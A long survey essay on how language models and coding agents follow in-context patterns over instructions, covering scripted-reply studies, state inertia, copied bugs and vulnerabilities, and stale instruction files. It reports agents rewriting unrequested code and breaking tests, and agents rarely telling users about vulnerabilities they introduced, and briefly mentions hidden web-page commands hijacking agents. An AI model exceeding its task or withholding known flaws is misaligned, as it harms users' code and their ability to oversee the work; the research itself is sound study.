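An appendix to the study partly tests whether tacit agreement explains the results. The user says at the start that they will hardcode the assistant's replies and stop at some point, and that the assistant should take care to give the instructed answer. Because the user wrote the wrong replies, their silence no longer suggests agreement. If tacit agreement were the whole explanation, models should now follow the instruction almost every time.

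Only GPT-5.2 came close to full compliance, rising from 73% to 90%. Compliance also rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (37% to 46%), Gemma-3 12B (14% to 54%), Gemma-3 27B (8% to 35%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7% to 11%), but fell for Llama 3.3 (100% to 52%). The average change was an increase of 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −25 to 41, so the six models together show no clear effect.

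The remaining failures are hard to explain as tacit agreement, at least if the models understood the announcement. The gains are only weak evidence for that explanation, because the announcement also repeats the instruction, and a simple reminder might have helped as much. Llama's drop averaged 48 points over many lengths. That is too large to be noise, though Camassa and Shiller explain it that way because they ran only 15 trials at each length.

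The test used only the "USA" instruction. The user's silence may be better evidence of agreement in the translation dialogues, where a user could have decided that French was fine, than when every question gets the answer "EU". Still, the user is just as silent when the scripted replies are varied, and two of the three models in the follow-up experiment did much better with varied replies. Copying might explain this difference, but agreement doesn't.

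Newer versions have since replaced the models in this study, so the exact rates describe early 2026. Camassa and Shiller's results can't show where a current model would cross over.

### Long conversations

A user who keeps repeating an instruction has clearly not agreed to drop it. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested this case on four older models (Gemma 7B, Gemma2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3). They wrote 28 instructions that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word, and placed them in conversations of up to 50 turns. The earlier turns came from collections of trivia questions and everyday dialogue. They edited all the assistant's earlier replies to follow the instruction in one version, edited them all to break it in another, and left them unchanged in a third.

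All four models complied most after compliant replies and least after deviating ones. Whether the earlier replies complied mattered more than whether the user stated the instruction in every message, only at the start, or never. The tendency to match earlier replies can also help the user. In the two smaller models, compliant replies were enough to produce compliance even when no message contained the instruction.

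Deviating replies are only part of the problem in long conversations. In another test, Robinette and colleagues inserted one deviating reply after 19 compliant ones, let the model answer several more questions, and checked its compliance at turn 25. Gemma2 27B complied 33.6% of the time. When the user repeated the instruction after each deviating reply, compliance rose to 77.5%. When another model instead rewrote those replies to comply, it rose only to 40.7%. If the rewriting worked as intended, something other than the bad examples, perhaps the distance from the original instruction, caused most of this failure. Reminders helped Gemma 7B less, raising its compliance from 57.5% to 64.3%.

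*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found models drifting from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The proposed cause, a common explanation for such drift, is that the instruction receives less attention as the conversation grows. This could happen even if no earlier reply had broken the instruction.

*IHDec* (2026) tests dialogues in which the user's requests conflict with the system message. Models follow the system message less as the turns add up, but replacing all the assistant's earlier replies with a neutral "I understand" reduced this decline. The number of turns stayed the same, so the replies themselves must have contributed, though the replacement also shortened the conversation's text.

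Models may also violate an instruction they can still restate. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measures this with a "knows-but-violates" rate. Over six turns, a model develops an idea under fixed constraints while the user either says only "Continue" or pushes for something more novel. A run counts toward the rate if the final proposal stretches or breaks a constraint but the model can restate the constraints with at least 80% accuracy. A reminder can still help because it makes the instruction recent again, even though it adds no information. In one example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns, then complied again after a reminder on the fourth.

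### When the user changes the request

In the tests so far, the earlier replies were wrong from the start. More often, an assistant spends many turns doing what the user asked, and then the user asks for something different. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, calls the failure to switch "state inertia". A lack of instructions can't excuse this failure, because the user's latest message asks for the change.

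Liao built 200 coding dialogues of about 8,000 tokens each. The user sets a requirement, such as using a particular library, and asks for code and tests that meet it. In the last message, the user changes the requirement, for example by asking for a different library. The dialogues cover eight kinds of change, with 25 examples of each. The inertia rate is the share of answers that stick with the old approach.

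The proposed remedy has two parts. First, Liao trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that fits the current state of the conversation over the one that fits an earlier state. Second, the model gives less attention to older turns. The fixed version subtracts 0.5 × *d* / 8 from each attention score, where *d* is how many turns back the text is. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so text from eight turns ago keeps about 61% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the current turn, and text from forty turns ago keeps about 8%. The system message is exempt. An adaptive version discounts old turns more steeply when the newest message closely resembles an earlier one, because corrections often reuse the words they correct.

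The results for Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, were as follows (lower is better):

| Change the user asks for | Original model | Fixed discount | Adaptive discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-oriented to functional code | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Unlimited memory to strict limits | 56% | 37% | 41% |
| One library to another | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Outdated syntax to current syntax | 48% | 48% | 43% |
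| Real database or network calls to mock ones in tests | 40% | 15% | 36% |
| A condition to its opposite | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| Old function parameters to new ones | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| Insecure code to secure code | 12% | 33% | 26% |
| Average | 41.5% | 37.4% | 37.6% |

Changes that affect the whole structure of the code were hardest. The remedy lowered the average by only about four points, and with the fixed discount most of the net gain came from mock tests. It also made the model more likely to keep insecure code after the user had asked for a secure version. Liao reports a larger improvement of 7.6 points, but measures it against a model with standard preference training, which did worse than the original model.

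In a second set of 140 dialogues, each with about 20,000 tokens of history, the original model sometimes followed an instruction to break a long pattern. After a long run of answers giving each country's capital, it switched to currencies 95% of the time when asked, and it switched from Shakespearean English to modern slang every time. But it changed from JSON logs to a table in only 25% of cases and avoided the letter "e" in only 5%. The two versions of the remedy raised the score for tables to 55% and 60%, and the average over all seven kinds of change from 66.4% to 74.3% and 72.9%.

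The order of events may help explain why these rates are often higher than Camassa and Shiller's. Liao's user gives the new instruction last, while in Camassa and Shiller's dialogues the instruction comes first and the contradicting replies follow. A spreadsheet agent can face either order, since the user may ask for year-month-day dates before or after the agent reads the sheet's 200 rows.

Repetition alone can also mislead a model about facts. In one of Liao's tests, a text of 16,000 tokens assigned a variable the same value about a hundred times and then a new value once, near the end. The original model gave the new value in 27% of trials, and the treated model in 78%.

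Discounting old turns would not help in every pattern conflict. In Camassa and Shiller's dialogues, the instruction is in the user's first message, so it would lose more weight than any of the scripted replies. In the spreadsheet, all 200 rows may arrive in one tool result, so the discount would affect them equally. A standing request, such as always using metric units, could also lose weight unless it was in the system message. Liao acknowledges a related problem with the adaptive version, which can treat a refinement of an earlier preference as a reversal and suppress information that still applies.

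Liao added a line to the system message saying that the model must prioritize the latest instruction, but this was not enough. On long chats, a judge model compared the prompted model's replies with the original model's, and the prompted model had a win rate of only 44.1%. The full remedy reached 59.0% with the adaptive discount. These experiments cover only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters.

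### A single contrary sentence

An instruction can lose its effect without a long pattern or any earlier replies. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 ordered pairs of words. The prompt tells the model to interpret one word as if it were another, and then asks it to complete a sentence. For illustration, take the words "mouse" and "letter". With no redefinition, the model completes "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "mouse" 18% of the time and "letter" almost never. After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", the figures are 2% and 59%. (These are averages over all the pairs.)

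The researchers then put one sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying how it related to either. Its effect depended on how it fitted the redefinition:

| Instruction | Sentence in between | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reverses from "mouse" to "letter" |
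| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reverses from "letter" to "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" becomes less likely, with no reversal |

Without a redefinition, the same sentences had little effect. The paper suggests that the model treats the redefinition as evidence about meaning, which later use of the word can confirm or undermine. People similarly reconsider what an earlier request meant in light of a later remark. If someone says that "letter" now means "mouse" but keeps using "mouse" normally, a listener could reasonably wonder whether the new rule still applies.

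A simpler explanation, that models are more likely to use a word they have just seen, fits most of the table. In both reversals, the model switched to the word in the intervening sentence, which was also the answer it would have preferred without the redefinition. The last row is harder to explain this way, because the sentence contains "mouse" and yet "mouse" becomes less likely. Testing invented words, which have no ordinary meaning for the model to return to, would help separate these explanations.

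## When existing code contradicts the request

A coding agent usually works on code that other people wrote, so the patterns it reads reflect their past decisions rather than its own earlier replies. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu and colleagues studied these patterns in 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI.

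Most of the trials use a small Python web application that manages tasks and projects. Three of its functions create, update and list tasks, and three more do the same for projects. Each function has its own file. The agent has to add a function that fetches a single task. The choice between a numeric and a string ID, described earlier, is one of six that the study covers, and hidden tests accept either form of each:

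| Choice | Form agents use by default | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | 1 | "1" |
| Field name | project_id | projectId |
| Reply format | plain | wrapped in a "data" field |
| Name of a yes/no field | completed | is_completed |
| Missing task | return an error directly | raise an error for a central handler |
| Priority label | look it up in a table | work through a chain of conditions |

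### Defaults and precedents

With the six existing functions deleted, the four agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs, with 15 runs per agent for each choice. The exception was one Sonnet run on priority labels. The defaults are the most direct way to write each function. For example, the agents return the ID as the application stores it and handle an error where it occurs. Because all four agents share these defaults, different starting preferences can't explain later differences between them.

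In the second stage, the researchers put the six functions back. When all six used the form the agents had avoided, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. They had used lookup tables in 59 of 60 runs, for instance, and now used them in none. Testing an agent on an empty project would therefore tell a developer little about what it does in a project with examples.

However, the task description in this stage told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects' guidelines do, so an agent that returned string IDs was obeying an instruction. The result shows that a pattern and an instruction to follow it can together outweigh a default, but not how strong the pattern is alone. The 360 runs are also less varied evidence than they appear, since they all repeat 24 combinations of agent and choice in one project.

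### Which examples count

An instruction to follow conventions settles less when the files disagree, because the agent still has to decide which convention to follow. Zhu and colleagues changed some of the files to one form and left the rest in the other. The table shows how often the agents used the form in the changed files:

| Form in the changed files | One task file | Two task files | Three task files | Three project files |
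|---|---|---|---|---|
| String ID | 22% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| projectId | 12% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrapped reply | 0% | 7% | 78% | 0% |
| is_completed | 0% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Central error handler | 45% | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| Lookup table (the default) | 45% | 72% | 100% | 12% |
| All six | 21% | 49% | 96% | 4% |

With no changed files, the rate was 0% for every choice, including the lookup table.

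The averages don't show how differently the agents' behavior changed as more files contained a pattern. One example was often enough to change how they handled errors, but they almost never wrote "is_completed" until all three task files used it. The agents' defaults don't explain these differences well. The figures for the lookup table, which the agents preferred on their own, are nearly the same as those for the central error handler, which they had never chosen unprompted.

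In log-odds, the average rises by about 1.3 from one task file to two and by about 3.3 from two to three. In the persona experiments described earlier, by contrast, later examples counted for less. But the designs differ, because changing a file here both adds an example of one form and removes one of the other, and changing the third task file removes the last disagreement among the task files. Averaging the rate over six choices can also distort the size of each step.

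The location of the examples mattered more than their number. When the three task files used one form and the three project files used the other, the agents followed the task files in 347 of 360 runs. With the forms swapped, they followed the project files in only 13. In all 45 Sonnet runs where some project files used string IDs, the model had those files in its context, and it discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs, so the agents had not simply overlooked the project files.

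Project files had some influence when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet wrapped its reply in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files did, and in all 15 when the project files did too. Zhu and colleagues note that the task files are both nearer to the new function in the project and more closely related to it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of location from that of relatedness.

Even among the task files, examples in some files had much more influence than examples in others. Sonnet returned a string ID in 10 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks, but in 3 when it was in the update file and 1 when it was in the create file. Given two examples, GPT-6 Sol returned string IDs in all 15 runs when the examples were in the update and list files, but in none of 15 when they were in the create and update files. On field names, Sonnet followed a single example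 in the list file in 11 runs, but never followed two examples placed elsewhere. Placement had no clear effect on Opus, which was tested only on IDs.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file matters so much. It may be because listing tasks is most like fetching one, since both only read data, while the other two functions change it. A programmer looking for something to copy would probably start there too. A model that only counted matching text would not behave this way.

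### Written rules and code examples

The third stage tests a real pattern conflict. All six functions use one form, and the task description asks for the other. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a written rule, with a code example of the new form, with both, and with neither. They counted a run as a success if the new function passed the tests and used the requested form. Successes out of 15 were:

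| Choice and agent | Neither | Written rule | Code example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ID, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Task ID, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Reply format, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Reply format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total out of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

For IDs, the written rule had to overcome the agents' default as well as the existing code, because both favoured numbers.

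With the code example, GPT-6 Sol returned a string ID every time and Sonnet never did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example acts as one more precedent, which competes with the six in the project. An example is also an unclear request, because a snippet containing a string ID doesn't show that the user cares about the ID's type. Sonnet may have treated the type as incidental.

The written rule was much less ambiguous because it specified the form to use and gave it precedence over the existing code. The study didn't test the rule without that priority clause, so the 59 successes show only that agents can follow an instruction that identifies the conflict and resolves it. A plain "return the ID as a string" might work just as well, since no output could satisfy both it and the pattern. But an agent might also read it as a mistake by someone who had forgotten how the other functions work.

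In a separate experiment, the rule worked in all 60 runs when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in an instruction file, a project file that the agent loads as standing instructions. Such files can be out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests 40 projects where the file and the code disagree.

### Open-source projects

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in four open-source web applications written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing functions to use one form or the other, then had the agents add a new function. All 945 working functions they could classify followed the most closely related code on error handling, and 355 of 417 did on the reply format.

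The second figure combines two very different results. When the related code used plain replies, which are also the agents' default, all 207 new functions used them too. When the related code used wrapped replies, 148 of 210 new functions (70%) did. So even in a real project, agents sometimes kept to their default, depending on the agent and the project. Sonnet wrapped its reply in every run in two of the projects but in none of 30 runs in the Go project, where GPT-6 Sol wrapped its reply every time.

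They then tested a written rule to wrap the reply when all the related code used plain replies. Without the rule, none of 120 runs wrapped the reply. With the rule in the instruction file, 117 of 120 wrapped it and passed the tests. The three failures were all Sonnet runs in the same project, and one of them wrapped the reply but failed a test.

### When the pattern is a mistake

In these trials, either form would have worked. But when existing code has bugs, continuing the pattern harms the user even if nobody has told the assistant not to.

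In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave Codex, an early OpenAI code model, prompts containing subtle bugs, such as loops that stop one step too soon. Codex wrote worse code after these prompts than after correct ones. Adding an instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap only a little.

McKenzie and colleagues explain that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy prompts, but the gap between their performance on clean and buggy prompts was also wider. In the training data, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by bugs. A model that predicts code well will therefore continue buggy code with more bugs, even though a programmer wants the best code it can write.

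Chen and colleagues argue that this is misalignment rather than inability. Codex can write better code, because it does so after clean prompts, and they assume it could also easily learn to recognise a request for correct code. If a model has both abilities and still writes worse code than the user wants, its disposition is at fault. They think it unlikely that buggy prompts confuse the model by being unfamiliar, because public code is full of such bugs. The assumption about recognising requests was the weaker part of their argument about Codex, but it is easier to accept for today's agents, which developers have trained to follow instructions.

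Later studies also found that bugs in context make completions worse, but not all of these studies measure copying. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed an operator in a partly written program and asked models to finish it. One such change cut the pass rate of the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model by more than half. But the changed line stays in the program, so a model could fail because it didn't detect the bug and work around it, without copying anything.

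A model can also reproduce a bug from its training data. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on Java code with known historical bugs, giving them only the code before each faulty line. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o it was 83%. The prompts did not include the faulty line, so memory is a likely source, though the preceding code may also lead to the same mistake. To show that a model copies bugs from its context, a study has to keep the task the same and change only the surrounding code.

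*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that all the models it tested sometimes completed code with deprecated functions, which a library's developers advise programmers to stop using, and that the surrounding code influenced how often this happened. But an old function can be correct if the project still runs on an old version of the library, where the new function may not exist. The existing calls are good evidence of which version is in use. In Liao's dialogues, described earlier, the user removes this doubt by asking for current syntax.

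### Code that someone has switched off

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores but a language model still reads. Disabled code is weak evidence of how new code should look, since someone chose to disable it. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that it influences models anyway.

The researchers collected 1,000 Python files, each with a defect that an automatic scanner had found. The defects ranged from security holes to code that is merely hard to maintain. The researchers cut out the faulty lines, put them back nearby as a comment, and asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. They then ran the scanner again to see whether the same defect had returned.

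The faulty comments raised the number of defects by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model, and by up to 58% in some positions. Harmless commented-out code had less effect. Removing the second half of each faulty comment or tagging it as vulnerable did not solve the problem. Because half a comment was often enough, Huang and colleagues conclude that the tools can complete a faulty pattern from a fragment, not just copy text. Some of these completions may also have come from memory, since the original files were public.

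They then told the tools not to refer to the commented-out code. This table shows the number of files with the defect, out of 1,000, when the comment was one line below the gap:

| Tool and model | No comment | Faulty comment | Faulty comment and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 |
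| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 |

Huang and colleagues report that the instruction to ignore the comment reduced defects by only 5% to 22%. This understates its effect, because the total includes many defects that appear even without the comment, which the instruction could not prevent. Of the extra defects that came with the comment, the instruction removed 55% for GPT-4o in Copilot and all of them for GPT-4o in Cursor, but only 29% and 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instruction had no priority clause, but it did name the material to ignore. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would respond.

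*Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that models trained to fill gaps in code treat a programmer's instruction in a comment as just another part of the file. The researchers trained two such models further on examples that put the instruction in a separate, marked section. With the same instructions, the average pass rate rose from 87.8% to 94.7% on one test and from 14.7% to 20.7% on a harder one. Those instructions described the missing code and did not contradict the code around it, so the gains don't show how the models would handle instructions that conflict with existing code.

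### Insecure code and current agents

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current agents. The researchers gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the nearby code. A model's memory is the same in both versions of a task, so memory alone can't explain a difference between them.

In the more realistic of their two experiments, they removed a section of code that had once contained a memory-safety bug from open-source projects such as FFmpeg and Ghostscript. The agent had to write the missing section from a short description that didn't mention the bug. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. When the agent completed smart-card software, for example, a related file either did or did not check that there was room for the data.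 The researchers then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original bug.

They ran 20 such pairs of tasks, five times each, with five agents. All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49, with the largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. The prompts did not tell the agents to follow existing conventions, so obedience can't explain this result, as it could in the second stage of *Precedent or Intent?*. There was no neutral version of the project to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the gap arose because insecure examples made the agents' code worse and how much because secure examples made it better.

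The other experiment does have a neutral version. Three agents wrote new web applications, either alone or next to up to five finished, unrelated ones. Existing insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. These effects are much smaller, probably because the agents didn't need to read the existing code.

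Insecure neighbours had little consistent effect when their flaws could not occur in the new application. The agents therefore seem to use particular pieces of code as templates. This argues against one interpretation of the Codex results, that a model lowers its general standard to match the poor code it sees.

### Asking for secure code

Sun and colleagues also tested three additions to the prompt. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap, as did a general reminder to follow good security practice, but with either one, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

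The warning also had a drawback in the web applications, where the agents benefited less from secure neighbouring code than when they were told to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that caution makes agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them pick out the bad parts.

These results look worse than those in *Precedent or Intent?*, where agents followed a written rule almost perfectly, but that rule named the exact form to use. An agent asked to avoid bugs must work out which of the existing patterns is a bug and what to write instead. The study behind these results did not test a specific instruction, such as to check the length of the data before copying it, and agents might well have followed one reliably.

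After three of the agents had written vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues asked them to review it for bugs, and the agents identified the right one in 69.9% of cases. In a separate branch of the same conversation, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents said they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project, which had the same kind of flaw.

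The review shows that the agents could catch many of these bugs, which supports the argument Chen and colleagues made about Codex. It doesn't prove that the agents knew about the bugs while writing. Asking about bugs may have prompted a search they would not otherwise have made, and the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so there is no false-alarm rate for comparison. An explanation given afterwards can also be wrong about the cause, though the experiment itself shows that the surrounding code made a difference.

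Users would mostly not have found out about the bug. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its final reply in 11.8% of the cases where its code was vulnerable, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. The other three agents never did. A warning would help even if the agent had good reason to match the existing code, and it would let the user decide whether to repair the older code too.

Each copied flaw also becomes an example for the next agent. In the web applications, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one when agents were told to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues studied only a single round of additions, so it is still unknown how quickly flaws would build up in a real project. That would depend partly on how many human reviewers catch.

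## When written project rules and existing code disagree

In *Precedent or Intent?*, a written rule nearly always overrode the existing code, but the rule was new and came with a statement that it took precedence. The rules in a project's instruction file are often older and rarely have such a statement. Suppose the file contains the line "Use print() for progress messages", but every module has since moved to Python's logging system. A user who asks for a new feature probably won't mention progress messages, so the agent has to choose between the written rule and the pattern in the code.

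### How the file reaches the model

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that when a session starts, the agent's software looks for an instruction file in the project and adds its text to the prompt, where it stays for the whole session. Xu and Wu describe how two agents do this in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt, under a notice that the instructions override any default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md in a user message too, inside a tag labelled as instructions, but without such a notice. Both agents also load a second file, which belongs to the user and applies to all their projects.

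The model sees existing code only when it opens a file with a tool, so the code is tool output. Instruction hierarchies rank tool output below user messages, and OpenAI's Model Spec gives it no authority of its own. A line in CLAUDE.md has about the same authority as a user's request, so it outranks existing code that contradicts it.

Many lines in these files describe the project rather than set rules for it. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules and 29.8% were descriptions, with the rest mostly commands to run and pointers to other documents. Even a line phrased as a rule, such as "Use print() for progress messages", may only record how the code looked when someone wrote the line. Zarzycki also found that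 74.0% of directives gave no reason, so an agent often can't tell whether a line describes an old habit or sets a new policy.

### How instruction files go out of date

Estimates of how many files developers never revise vary widely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that, in private repositories from 27 companies, developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration artifacts after first committing them. That figure covers about 14 months and includes tool settings and packaged commands as well as instruction files. Open-source developers seem to revise their files more. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found no later edits to 38% of instruction files, though it followed the typical file for only about two months. In the popular repositories Zarzycki studied, the share was 18.2%. *Agent READMEs* (2025) also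 concluded that developers actively maintain these files.

A file that nobody has edited may still be accurate, and regular edits don't guarantee that every line is current. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) traced three outdated lines in active projects. The lines had survived two, four and thirteen later edits to their files.

Dead references, which point to code that no longer exists, are easier to count. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on 356 public repositories and found dead references in the instruction files of 23.0% of them. The typical affected repository had only one. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were clearly out of date. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. More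 than half of those were wrong from the day someone wrote them.

Rules about how code should be written are less reliable than these maps of where things are. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others, and 33 of them (18%) were already broken when the developers wrote them down. In 26 of those cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Some of these rules state a goal. One project banned imports of a library called MUI because "we are actively removing it", and its code contained 132 such imports at the time. Here the code is outdated, and an agent that matched it would add to the work of removing the library.

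Two instruction files in the same project can also disagree. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dawarich, a location-tracking application whose AGENTS.md specifies one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and whose CLAUDE.md specifies another. The researchers compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different files and found divergent guidance in 16.1%.

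None of these figures measures how often a style rule, such as the one about print, stops matching the code. A checker can detect a missing folder, but it can't determine which of two working styles a team now prefers.

### Following a file that no longer fits

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file called for another. The conventions covered 16 choices, such as how to report progress, store amounts of money or signal errors. Each choice appeared in both directions, so the file called for print in some projects and logging in others. This kept a model's own preference for one convention from biasing the overall results toward the file or the code.

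The agent had to add a feature that required four or five of these choices. The request described only what the feature should do. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. The second condition added one sentence to the user's own instruction file.

Without that sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. Both agents mostly followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds. In the other two, money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Based on the reported totals, these two kinds account for at least 24 of the 49 choices in which Claude Code did not follow the file.

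Xu and Wu don't explain the exceptions. Claude Code may have given the existing code more weight where the new feature had to work with it, because a mismatch there can produce wrong results. For example, if existing functions store money in cents and a new one returns dollars, adding the two gives the wrong total, whereas a print statement beside logging calls only makes the code untidy.

Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and said that their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". A user who read that reply could at least learn of the conflict. Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs.

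In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file. It removed a median of 198 lines from nine files in these runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. In one project, it replaced a set of named values called Column with plain text constants, and the tests could no longer import Column. Xu and Wu had restored the original tests after each run, so a failure shows that the agent broke an existing interface, though the rewritten program may still have worked. But the user had asked only for a feature, and any other program that relied on Column would have broken too.

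### Adding one sentence

The extra sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. It reversed the result:

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
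| Runs reporting a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs rewriting existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs passing all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices matching the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence contains two requests, one about which source to follow and one about reporting, and Xu and Wu did not test them separately. For Claude Code, the first request must have caused most of the increase, because without the sentence the agent already reported conflicts but still followed the file. For Codex CLI, having to look for inconsistencies may also have helped.

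The sentence gave the right answer in all 40 projects because Xu and Wu had made the file the outdated source every time. In the project that was removing MUI, the same sentence could lead an agent to import MUI again. A sentence that always favoured the file would fix that case but bring back the problem with print. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies helps in both cases because the user can then correct whichever source is wrong. Ghimire and Damian recommend that developers mark which rules are goals so that agents don't have to guess.

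### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents followed written rules when existing code contradicted them. The workspace contained a STYLE.md file with ten rules, and existing modules that broke either four or all ten of them. A script issued programming tasks one at a time, each requiring different logic, so the agent couldn't use a single template for all of them. In 39 trials, with three models in one agent and a second agent of a different design, the agents followed STYLE.md on every decision where it conflicted with the existing code.

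In some of these trials, the document called for good practice and the code showed bad practice, so a competent agent might have followed good practice without reading the document. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore reversed the two, so that the document called for worse habits than the code showed. One was handling money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents adopted the worse habits. Neither source was edited in any trial to remove the contradiction.

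This comparison was not among the four predictions Mohammadi and colleagues specified in advance. They call it post hoc but list it with their confirmatory results. An unplanned comparison deserves some suspicion because researchers can pick out a striking pattern after seeing the data. But chance is unlikely to explain 39 trials without an exception, and the reversed version tested the most obvious alternative explanation.

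Another experiment tested the effect of a bad standard. With ten trials per condition, the agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard matched the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard specified the worse form. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it.

The 33% also qualifies the main finding. With no standard to contradict the code, agents used the better form it showed only a third of the time. The written standard therefore contradicted a pattern that had only a weak influence on the agents. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents nearly always followed unanimous precedents, perhaps because that code was more closely related to the new function. Xu and Wu did not run their projects without an instruction file, so it is unclear how strongly the code alone would have influenced their agents.

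### Whether the ranking of sources explains it

Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agent followed the document rather than the code because of the document's authority, its prose form or the order in which the agent read the two. Xu and Wu attribute the result to authority. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. In Xu and Wu's view, the same training gives an outdated line in CLAUDE.md priority over the code it once described.

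Two predictions follow from this explanation. Agents should follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and a sentence that gives the code precedence should reverse the outcome, because that sentence is also an instruction. Both predictions held. Codex CLI followed the file even more often than Claude Code did, although it lacks Claude Code's emphatic notice, so the notice is evidently not necessary.

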